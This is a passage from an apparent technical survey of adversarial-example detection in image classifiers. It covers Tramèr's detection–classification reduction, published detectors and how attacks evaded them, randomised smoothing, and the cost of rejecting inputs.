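If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search begins. It is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted input x′ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

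d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector can accept it only as y. The classifier returns y either way. It can err only on natural inputs where the detector also fails, so its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, since it copies every label the detector gives.

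The budget halves because the attacker's move and the search each use up half of it.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number, and that the only natural inputs are 0, in class A, and 10, in class B. The attacker's budget ε is 6. The detector accepts anything up to 1 as A and anything from 9 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between. An attacker who starts from 0 can go no higher than 6, and one who starts from 10 can go no lower than 4. Neither attacker can reach a number that the detector accepts under the wrong label, so the detector is robust at distance 6.

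The constructed classifier should then be robust at distance 3. Suppose the attacker changes the input from 0 to 2.5. The detector rejects 2.5, so the classifier searches from −0.5 to 5.5. The only accepted numbers in that range are those up to 1, which are all A, so the classifier correctly returns A. If the attacker exceeded the smaller budget of 3 and changed the input from 0 to 5, the classifier would search from 2 to 8, find no accepted numbers, and have to guess.

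The same line shows why the factor is two. The best possible detector accepts only 0 and 10, so it withstands any change smaller than 10. The best possible classifier divides the line at 5 and withstands only changes smaller than 5. An input at exactly 5 could have come from 0 or 10, so no classifier can label it reliably, but a detector only has to reject it.

Tramèr compares this relation to one that engineers have long known from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

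### From a classifier to a detector

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Tramèr's detector runs the classifier on x̂ and rejects x̂ if the class changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. Otherwise, the detector accepts the classifier's label.

For example, a classifier on the line might divide A from B at 5, with a budget ε of 6. The detector searches within 3 of each input for a change of class, so it rejects the numbers between 2 and 8. An attacker who moves 0 to 6 gets the classifier to return B, but the detector rejects 6 because the class changes at 5.

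The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the detector accepts an altered input x̂ with a wrong label. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so everything within ε/2 of x̂ must get that wrong label. Since x̂ is at most ε from the original input x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier therefore gives the midpoint the wrong label, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right within ε/2 of x.

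A simpler detector could search the full distance ε around x̂. Its search would include the original x, so if the classifier labelled x correctly, the detector would find that x and x̂ have different labels. But it would also reject every natural input within ε of a class boundary. Using the midpoint lets a detector search half as far and reject fewer natural inputs.

Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, which is slightly too general because the result relies on midpoints. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have midpoints, since the average of two images lies halfway between them. But if 0 and 10 were the only possible inputs, there would be no midpoint. A classifier that labelled 0 as A and 10 as B would count as robust at distance 5, because no other input lies that close to either. The detector built from it would accept 10 as B even if the attacker had changed it from 0.

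Building a classifier from a detector preserves accuracy on natural images, but building a detector from a classifier lowers it, because the detector also rejects natural images that lie near a decision boundary. The detector's accuracy on natural images equals the classifier's robust accuracy, which can be far lower than the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

### What published detectors would imply

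Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for fourteen published detectors. He converted each team's results into a robust accuracy at distance ε, and compared it with the best classifier he knew of at distance ε/2. Most of the teams had reported only separate error rates, so he added the rates together:

R_det(ε) ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary classification error

The false negative rate is the share of altered images that the detector misses. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of at most 19% and an ordinary error of 5% on CIFAR-10. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. Adding the three rates may count the same image twice, so the teams' results could imply even higher robust accuracy.

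The claims for twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The detectors of Feinman, Roth and Yin were described earlier. The others come from Raghuram, Miller, Lee and Li, each with colleagues, and from Ma and Liu.

| Detector | Distance | ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection, at ε | Best known classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
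| Yin | ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

One detection claim on MNIST fails even without the theorem. Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, but that budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker could usually replace a 7 with a genuine 2, which no detector could distinguish from clean data.

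Many of these teams had only measured how often their detector caught a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr took those rates as estimates of the worst case. Some of the teams could fairly object to that comparison. Tramèr argues, though, that the papers generally concluded that the detector was robust to all attacks. His criticism would not apply to a team that claimed only to catch the attacks it tested.

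The check can identify excessive claims, but passing it does not confirm that a claim is true. Roth's detector is one of the two that passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. The check also cannot be used on a paper that gives only a single AUC figure, which is not enough to derive a robust error. Papers on the recent vision-language detectors mainly report their results this way.

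### The record in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr made these comparisons. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a better attack. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. That classifier, published in 2024, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Another classifier scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

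These scores still do not support the strongest detection claims. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so no model on the list can exceed 73.71% at 10/255. Lee's results imply 81% robust accuracy at that budget, and Li's imply 80% at 13/255. Ma and Liu's imply 96% at 2/255, which is more than the record holder achieves on unaltered images.

Applying the reverse construction to the best classifier on record would give a detector with a robust accuracy of about 74% for changes of up to 16/255. But that detector would also reject or mislabel about 26% of unaltered images, compared with the 6% that the classifier mislabels.

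### Whether computing power could make the difference

Nobody can run Tramèr's classifier on real images because it would have to search too many candidates. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. The classifier could use a gradient search instead of checking them all, but that search can miss an accepted image.

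A detector's makers could therefore accept the theorem and see no problem. They never claimed that their method was a practical classifier, and it may be unremarkable that an impossibly slow classifier would beat the record. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make a classifier more robust. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for one synthetic task, a more robust classifier needs more training data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so a lack of computing power does not seem to explain the lower accuracy on new images. Tramèr's construction adds no training data and uses its extra computation only after training, so it would be surprising if it broke the record.

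This part of the argument relies on what researchers currently know how to do, and Tramèr acknowledges that he has no proof. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, because human vision copes efficiently with small changes to them.

Later work partly supports the doubters. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that computation after the input arrives can provide robustness that no fixed model with a comparable training budget can. The proof uses an artificial task in which each correct answer must carry a long calculation some steps further. An attacker can feed a model its own answers until the calculation reaches a stage that the model cannot continue from, then encrypt the question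 so that the defender cannot tell which stage that is. A fixed model fails on that question, but a defender who can keep computing carries out the missing steps.

The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and on a generative task, in which a question has many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether something similar can happen in classification, where each input has one correct label. They also point out that Tramèr's reduction does not cover their setting. Their attacker may submit any input, both sides have limited computing power, and their detector succeeds if it flags attacks at a different rate from natural inputs, without needing to judge each one correctly.

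The experimental evidence on whether extra computation makes models more robust is mixed. Croce and colleagues tested image defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attacks, none was more robust than a fixed model, and all were slower, which supports Tramèr's premise. Zaremba and colleagues found that language models resist many kinds of attack better when they reason for longer, but other researchers found that longer reasoning can make models less resistant when the attacker can see it.

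A related weakness of the comparison with RobustBench is that the leaderboard's rules exclude defences that run an optimisation loop for each input, because such defences often only make attacks harder to compute. Tramèr's classifier runs such a loop, so the published records provide little direct evidence of what slow classifiers can do.

### Changes that the budget does not describe

Both of Tramèr's constructions use one distance measure and one budget. They don't apply to an attacker who crops or blurs a picture, as the people behind the phishing pages did, unless somebody finds a distance measure that describes those changes.

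The proof fails for adversarial patches, such as stickers, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. If one sticker covers 50 pixels in the top left corner of a picture and another covers 50 in the bottom right, the inequality would require a single patch of at most 100 pixels to cover both. But a patch that reached both corners would have to cover far more. Tramèr leaves open whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying images correctly despite them.

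Randomising the detector is a less promising way around Tramèr's theorem. Tramèr assumes fixed functions only for simplicity and notes that the results extend easily to randomised ones. They should therefore also apply to the detector that did best against Carlini and Wagner, which relied on random dropout.

The word "nearly" in his title also matters in practice. At the same budget, detection is easier than classification, and a defender who only detects adversarial inputs can withstand changes twice as large as one who must classify them correctly. Whether that is worth having depends on the application. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, doubling a budget of 4/255 gives 8/255, which is still hard to see.

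### Guarantees for classifiers that may reject

Some detectors come with a mathematical proof, so no later attack within their assumptions can break them. The reverse construction suggests how to make one. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained networks that let them prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget alters its label. If the proof fails for an image, the defender rejects it. This catches every adversarial example in the test set, but it also rejects some unaltered images, including some that are safe but that the method cannot prove safe. On MNIST, one of their networks has an error provably below 5.8% for ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.1.

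In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (2021), Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter built rejection into training by adding an "abstain" class. They used interval bound propagation, which starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take within the budget and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If the output limits show that every permitted change leads to either the correct class or "abstain", the image is provably safe.

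For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their provable robust error is 63.63%, and for up to 16/255 it is 67.92%. The guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on unaltered images. The first network gets 55.6% of them wrong and the second 66.37%, compared with about 6% for the leading model on RobustBench. That model has no comparable proof, and the evidence for its robustness is limited to the attacks it has withstood. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to several abstain classes.

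These detectors satisfy all the premises of Tramèr's theorem, and they perform about as it predicts. The best certified classifier he found had a provable accuracy of 39% at 4/255, which by the reverse construction gives a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. He put the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues at 37% at the same 8/255. At 16/255, the corresponding figures were 33% and 32%. He considers this match weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certificates, since a defender with enough time could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible change.

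#### When the defender sees a whole batch

Tramèr's detector evaluates each input separately. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that restriction and gives a guarantee against any altered input, however large the alteration. The defender has labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and must decide which test inputs to label and which to reject.

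The batch is essential because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it a thousand times. A detector that looks at one input at a time will make the same mistake a thousand times, whereas a defender with the whole batch can see a suspicious cluster. Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for such clusters:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c of the same type that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that h still accepts.
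3. Reject every input on which h and c disagree, and repeat until no such c exists.

The proof relies on the true labelling rule being one of the candidates for c. If h still mislabelled many accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. False alarms are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

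The size of the guarantee depends on how flexible the classifiers are. The usual measure is the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible combination. A classifier that marks one interval on a line as positive has a VC dimension of 2. It can label two points in any way, but it cannot mark the outer two of three points as positive and leave out the middle one. With n training examples and n test inputs, define

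r = √( (2v/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron mislabels at most a fraction r of the test inputs and would reject at most a fraction r of the original, unaltered ones. This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and h. For intervals, with δ = 0.01, r is about 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some problems, any algorithm needs about this many training examples and test inputs.

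The guarantee requires that the true labelling rule is of the chosen type and does not change between training and use. It does not limit how many altered inputs Rejectron rejects, so an attacker who alters half of a batch may cause it to reject half. The formula is of little use for neural networks because they are very flexible. If the VC dimension is as large as the number of training examples, r is greater than 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

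Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the approach with neural networks in *Two Heads are Better than One*. A version of Rejectron had a robust accuracy of 14.5% on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed to defeat it, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It rejected nothing in the setting that produced this score, and it did worse in the other settings.

They then combined the batch with Tramèr's reverse construction. Their defender trains a network on the training images and on the unlabelled test images, and uses a gradient search to reject any image that lies close to a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, with the same small type of network and the same budget, they report the following robust accuracies:

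| Defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 44.8% |
| With the test batch, no rejection (best earlier method) | 54.1% |
| With rejection, no test batch | 63.4% |
| With both | 73.9% |

They checked the last figure against Tramèr's theorem. The best classifier at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 79%, so a reported figure above 79% for a detector at 8/255 would have been suspect. They reported a lower figure for their detector.

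The gain from rejection alone is less certain than the table suggests. In another test in the same paper, Palumbo and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that could reject inputs and reduced its robust accuracy to 45.8%, barely above the figure without rejection. The batch also seems to explain little of the final score, since accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.5% when they left the test images out of the training. A more likely explanation is that the defender trains the final network after the attacker has submitted the images, using random choices that the attacker cannot see, so the attacker has to practise on copies.

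## What a class change tells a detector, and what the detector can do

When a car's classifier labels a sign "speed limit 80", the detector has the image and the label but not the true class, so it cannot check the label directly. It can change something that should not affect the output, such as the number of shades in the image or a few of the network's internal values, and see whether the output changes. It can also watch for the output to change by itself from one video frame or temperature reading to the next.

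A class change is a switch of the output from one label to another. An attack can cause one, but so can a harmless transformation of the image or a real change in the world, such as the start of a fire.

### Simplifying the image

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified version. One simplification, or squeezer, reduces the number of brightness levels. With one bit per pixel, values below 0.5 round to 0 and the rest to 1, which erases an attacker's change from 0.1 to 0.4. Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. This removes isolated bright specks, which rounding leaves in place.

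Write g(x) for the list of class probabilities and s(x) for the squeezed image. The suspicion score is

score(x) = Σᵢ | g(x)ᵢ − g(s(x))ᵢ |

which ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a natural photograph scores 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and 0.90 and 0.10 after smoothing. Its suspicion score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. An altered cat that goes from 0.95 for dog to 0.90 for cat has a suspicion score of 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7. The detector tries several squeezers, keeps the largest score and flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the natural images they tuned it on exceeded it. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14, which means that simplifying the image has to move 57% of the probability from some classes to others.

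On average, the detector caught 98.15% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The false positive rates were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%. But on CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of images made with the simple fast gradient sign method and 55% of those made with its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because both attacks make larger changes than the others, and the squeezers are best at removing small changes.

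Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, exploited this with existing attacks. Some standard attacks have a setting for how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. One such attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time at the value Xu and colleagues had used, and 96% of the time at a higher value, with about five times the distortion. An image far inside the wrong class tends to keep its wrong label when simplified.

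The MNIST results are more favourable to the detector. Xu and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack by He and colleagues, designed to produce both a wrong label and a low suspicion score. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on the changes, but only 1% of the time when each pixel could change by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen reported nearly 100% success on MNIST, but their attacks changed some pixels by 0.9 or more, so the two results are compatible. Rounding suits handwritten digits because they are already almost black and white.

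Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. According to Tramèr, their ImageNet figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 67% for ℓ2 changes of up to 1.0. His theorem makes that doubtful, and the best classifier he knew of achieved 54% for changes of up to 0.5.

### Adding noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds random noise to the image and tracks how the noise changes the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The detector uses logits because noise alone does not usually restore an altered image's original label. The noise raises the probability of the true class, but on average not enough to make it the highest.

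Let y be the label the classifier gives and z any other class. The detector measures how much noise η raises the score of z relative to that of y:

g(z) = [ f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η) ] − [ f_z(x) − f_y(x) ]

The detector adds noise to many copies of an image labelled y and averages how much another class's score rises relative to y's. It then subtracts the average rise for natural images with label y and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose noise usually raises the cat score of natural dog images by 1 point relative to their dog score, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rise for an image labelled "dog" is 4 points, it is (4 − 1)/0.5 = 6 standard deviations above normal. The detector flags the image and gives "cat" as the likely original label.

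Roth and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. They found that altered images lie in narrow cones surrounded by the original class, so a random step tends to lead back towards that class. Their test caught 99.1% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Against an informed attacker, they claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. That attacker looked for images whose wrong label held up on average over 100 noisy copies.

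Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, replied that an attacker should imitate natural images instead of trying to resist noise. For this attack, which they call logit mimicry, they recorded the average class scores of natural images in the target class, with and without noise, and searched for an altered image with similar scores in both conditions. They also built stronger detectors by training small neural networks on the same scores. The table shows their detection rates on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%.

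| Detector | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry | Mimicry aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Network trained on standard attacks | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | – |
| Network trained on mimicry | – | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The attack averaged over noise resembles the one Roth and colleagues used in their own adaptive test. It made the statistical test look far stronger than it was. In the last row, Hosseini and colleagues repeatedly attacked the detector and retrained it on the images that got through, but a new attack could still evade it.

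Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of the class scores cannot reveal adversarial examples. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one dataset, but Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the same test supports it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats an earlier explanation for the failure, that people wrongly expect a test built for certain adversarial examples to work on all of them.

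### Altering the classifier

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, leave the image alone and alter the classifier. In their most successful version, they reverse the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons and keep only altered copies with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. The label change rate of an image is the share of copies that disagree with the original classifier:

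ς(x) = (copies that give x a different label) / (all copies)

With 0.5% of the neurons altered on CIFAR-10, the average rate was about 5% for natural images that the classifier labelled correctly and 34% for images altered with one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

Running hundreds of copies on every image would be slow, so the detector runs them one at a time and stops when the evidence is clear. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. With the CIFAR-10 settings, each copy that disagrees multiplies the ratio by about 0.82, and each copy that agrees multiplies it by about 1.013. The detector flags the image if the ratio falls below 1/19 and accepts it if the ratio rises above 19. Fifteen disagreements in a row are enough to flag an image, but accepting one takes more than 230 agreements in a row, because most copies agree about most images and a single agreement is therefore weak evidence.

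Wang and colleagues report detection rates of 96.4% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, but the false alarm rates are high, at 10.3% of normal images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, noticed that standard attacks tend to produce images whose top two classes have similar probabilities and whose label often changes when dropout switches off part of the network. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines its best candidates, to look for altered images without this pattern. On one CIFAR-10 network, these images got past the altered-classifier test more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 6% for standard altered images. The average success rate of the defences they tested fell by 35%, although the search did not target any particular defence.

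Newer detectors, such as the one by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, still use this kind of comparison, but as one signal among several.

### Comparing video frames

In video, a detector can observe class changes without having to provoke them. If a car's camera records 30 frames a second, a sign in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. Signs do not turn into other signs, so a label that goes from "stop" to "speed limit" and back within a few frames is suspicious. This check works best against an attacker who can alter only some of the frames, because the wrong labels stand out from the rest.

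An attacker who knows about the comparison needs the same wrong label in every frame. Successive frames show the same stickers on the same sign from nearly the same angle, so a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The classifier may therefore give the same wrong label in all 60 frames, with no class change. If the frames were independent, a sticker with a 90% chance of success in each would succeed in all 60 only about 0.2% of the time.

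Class changes also occur without an attack. A shadow or a passing lorry can briefly change a sign's label, and the label can also change because the car has reached another sign. The detector therefore also has to track each object's position so that it doesn't mistake the next sign for a changed label on the last one.

### Honest images that flip and altered images that do not

Wang and colleagues explain their results by distance from the class boundary. If an attack moves an image just across the boundary, a slightly different classifier may put it back in its original class. But natural images can lie near a boundary too. On CIFAR-10, the label change rate was 32% for natural images that the classifier had mislabelled, almost the same as the 34% for images from the Carlini and Wagner attack.

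Wang and colleagues count these mislabelled natural images as adversarial and include them in their detection rates. That makes sense for an operator who only wants to avoid wrong labels, but these detections are false alarms for one who wants to know whether somebody is attacking the system.

An altered image can also be further from the boundary than a natural one. Roth and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for altered images and 0.27 for natural ones. Their attack used its whole budget instead of stopping once the label changed. Their detector could still recognise these images by how the class scores moved, but a test that only looks for a changed label could easily miss them.

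The number line from the previous section shows both errors. Suppose inputs below 5 belong to class A and the rest to class B, and the detector flags any input that changes class when moved by 1 in either direction. It flags an unaltered 4.5, because 5.5 is in B. If an attacker changes 0 to 8, the detector accepts the result as B, because 7 and 9 are also in B.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the detector's true positive rate to its false positive rate. For the altered-classifier test on CIFAR-10, this ratio is 90.6/26, or about 3.5. For Roth's noise test, it is 99.1/0.2, or about 500, as long as attackers use the standard attack. Against logit mimicry, it is 2.2/5, or 0.44, so an operator who knew that attackers were using mimicry should be slightly less suspicious of an image after an alarm than before it.

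### Spoofed events trigger a check, masked events do not

In the wildfire network, the base station outputs either "fire" or "no fire", and nearly always "no fire". A spoofed event switches the output to "fire". That switch can trigger a check, such as requesting new readings or looking at a camera, before the base station sends a crew. Since fires are rare, even a resource-intensive check is practical every time.

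A masked fire leaves the output at "no fire", so a check that runs only after a class change will not run. The base station makes a decision every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Nearly all of them are correctly "no fire", and the station can't tell from the output which ones are wrong. If it also makes one check a day at a random time, the check has about an 8% chance of falling within a masked fire that burns for two hours, since the fire covers 12 of the 144 decisions.

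The asymmetry depends on which output is normal. If the base station has already declared a fire, an attacker who wants to hide it has to switch the output back to "no fire", and that class change can trigger a check.

Similarly, if stickers make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car at least has a label it can check. If they make the system miss the sign entirely, its output is "no sign" both before and after the sign comes into view.

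Provoking a class change can sometimes reveal a masked event. In the masked fire described earlier, two honest nodes reported more than 70 °C, but the rule required three hot nodes. If the base station also tried a rule that required only two, its output would switch to "fire". Trying a second rule is much like running an altered copy of a classifier. But the looser rule would cause a false alarm whenever two neighbouring thermometers failed in the same way, and it would not help if the attacker controlled every node the fire had reached.

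### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns the idea of testing a label with noise into a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label wins. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 size below the following radius can alter the winner:

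radius = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from bounding how much an attacker can change the vote. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case for the defender, the class boundaries are flat and at right angles to the move. The winner's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). At r = 1.16, r/σ is about 2.33, so both probabilities are Φ(0), or 50%. The runner-up could win if the image moves any further.

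In practice, the defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. If all of 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, this gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.23. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, also hides much of the picture. Engineers usually train the classifier on noisy images to compensate, but it still tends to lose accuracy.

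The guarantee certifies that a label is stable, whether or not an attacker has altered the input. An attacker might change an image by an ℓ2 distance of 3, far enough into the wrong class that 99% of its noisy copies get the wrong label. The altered image then gets a certificate with a radius of 1.16, just as a natural image would.

The certificate is more useful if the defender knows that the attacker's budget is less than 1.16. The original image must then lie within the certified radius, where the classifier gives it the same label as the altered image, so the alteration did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the classifier may have mislabelled the original. Certificates can also replace the search in Tramèr's detector, which rejects an input if its class changes within ε/2.

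### When rejection is worth its cost

Rejecting an input avoids a possible error but has a cost of its own. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for character recognition in the 1950s, compares the two costs. Let an error cost 1, a rejection cost c and a correct label cost nothing. If the label has a probability p of being correct, accepting it costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting costs less when

c < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 − c

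If the loss from a rejection is a tenth of the loss from an error, c is 0.1 and the system should reject any label with a confidence below 0.9. Accepting a label with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for rejecting it, so the system should accept. At a confidence of 0.70, the expected loss from accepting rises to 0.30, and the system should reject the label.

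Errors often have different costs. Suppose missing a fire costs 1,000, sending a crew to an empty hillside costs 10 and checking a camera costs 1. If the probability of a fire is q, doing nothing costs 1,000q on average and sending a crew costs 10(1 − q). Checking the camera has the lowest average cost when q is between 0.1% and 90%, so the base station should check even when the probability of a fire is only 1%.

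Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are right. An engineer can check them on natural images, for example by confirming that about 99% of labels with a confidence of 0.99 are correct. That average does not apply to images that an attacker has selected because the classifier mislabels them. If an attacker finds an altered image with a confidence of 0.99 in the wrong label, the expected loss from accepting it under the rule is 0.01, but the actual loss is 1.

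Raising the threshold to 0.995 would only make the attacker aim for a confidence of 0.996, and it would reject more natural images. The attacks Sharma and Chen used already have a setting for this kind of confidence. Because attackers can adjust to the threshold, the rule works much better on natural uncertainty, such as a blurred sign, than on attacks.

### Restoring the label, asking a person or falling back

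A detector that can guess the original label could restore it instead of rejecting the image. Roth and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the label from the noise test's results. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on natural images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. Against their informed attacker, accuracy on attacked images was 56.0%.

Even a small loss of accuracy on natural images matters when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million images, restoration corrects about 90 of the 100 attacks but causes about 2,000 additional errors on natural images. If all errors are equally harmful, restoration is worthwhile only when more than about one image in 450 is an attack. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. When attacks are rare, the system could keep the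 original label and treat the guessed label as a reason to check the image again.

A person is a good judge of most altered images, since the attacker's changes are usually too small to affect human vision. The main problem is the workload. If a service receives a million natural images a day and its detector has a 5% false positive rate, 50,000 of them go to reviewers. At a minute each, that is about 830 hours of work, or more than 100 people working eight-hour days. With false temperature readings, a person is no better than the base station at spotting them from the numbers alone. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a camera picture, or a way to test the sensor itself, such as attestation, which challenges the device to prove that its software is unaltered.

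Xu and colleagues point out that an online service may also be able to identify and exclude a malicious client before an attack succeeds. Their CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of failed attempts. If alarms were independent, ten failed attempts would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one, but ten natural images would have a 40% chance. A service that banned users after a single alarm would therefore ban many honest ones.

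If there is no time to ask anybody, the system needs a safe default action. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base. A car might slow down, although stopping on a motorway could be more dangerous than misreading a sign. In the wildfire network, ignoring a suspicious reading could hide a fire if the reading is accurate.

### Attackers who want a rejection

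The usual measures of robustness count rejecting an altered input as a success for the defender. That is reasonable if the attacker wants a wrong label, but some attackers would be satisfied with a rejection. A rival who wants to stop a drone from delivering parcels succeeds if the drone keeps rejecting its sensor data and returning to base. Someone who wants to get banned pictures past a team of reviewers could first send them thousands of harmless pictures altered to look suspicious. At a minute each, 10,000 of these would take about 167 hours to review.

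Forcing a rejection can also be easier than forcing an error. The detector from the previous section rejects numbers between 2 and 8, accepts lower numbers as A and accepts higher ones as B. An attacker who starts from 0 has to move the input more than 8 before the detector accepts it as B, but only slightly more than 2 to get it rejected. Widening the rejected range makes errors harder to cause and rejections easier.

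Chow's rule does not account for this if the defender treats c as a fixed penalty for an occasional rejection. With c = 0.1, ten forced rejections count as much as one error, and an attacker may be able to force thousands. Each rejection can also do more harm as they accumulate, because the reviewers fall behind and real cases have to wait.

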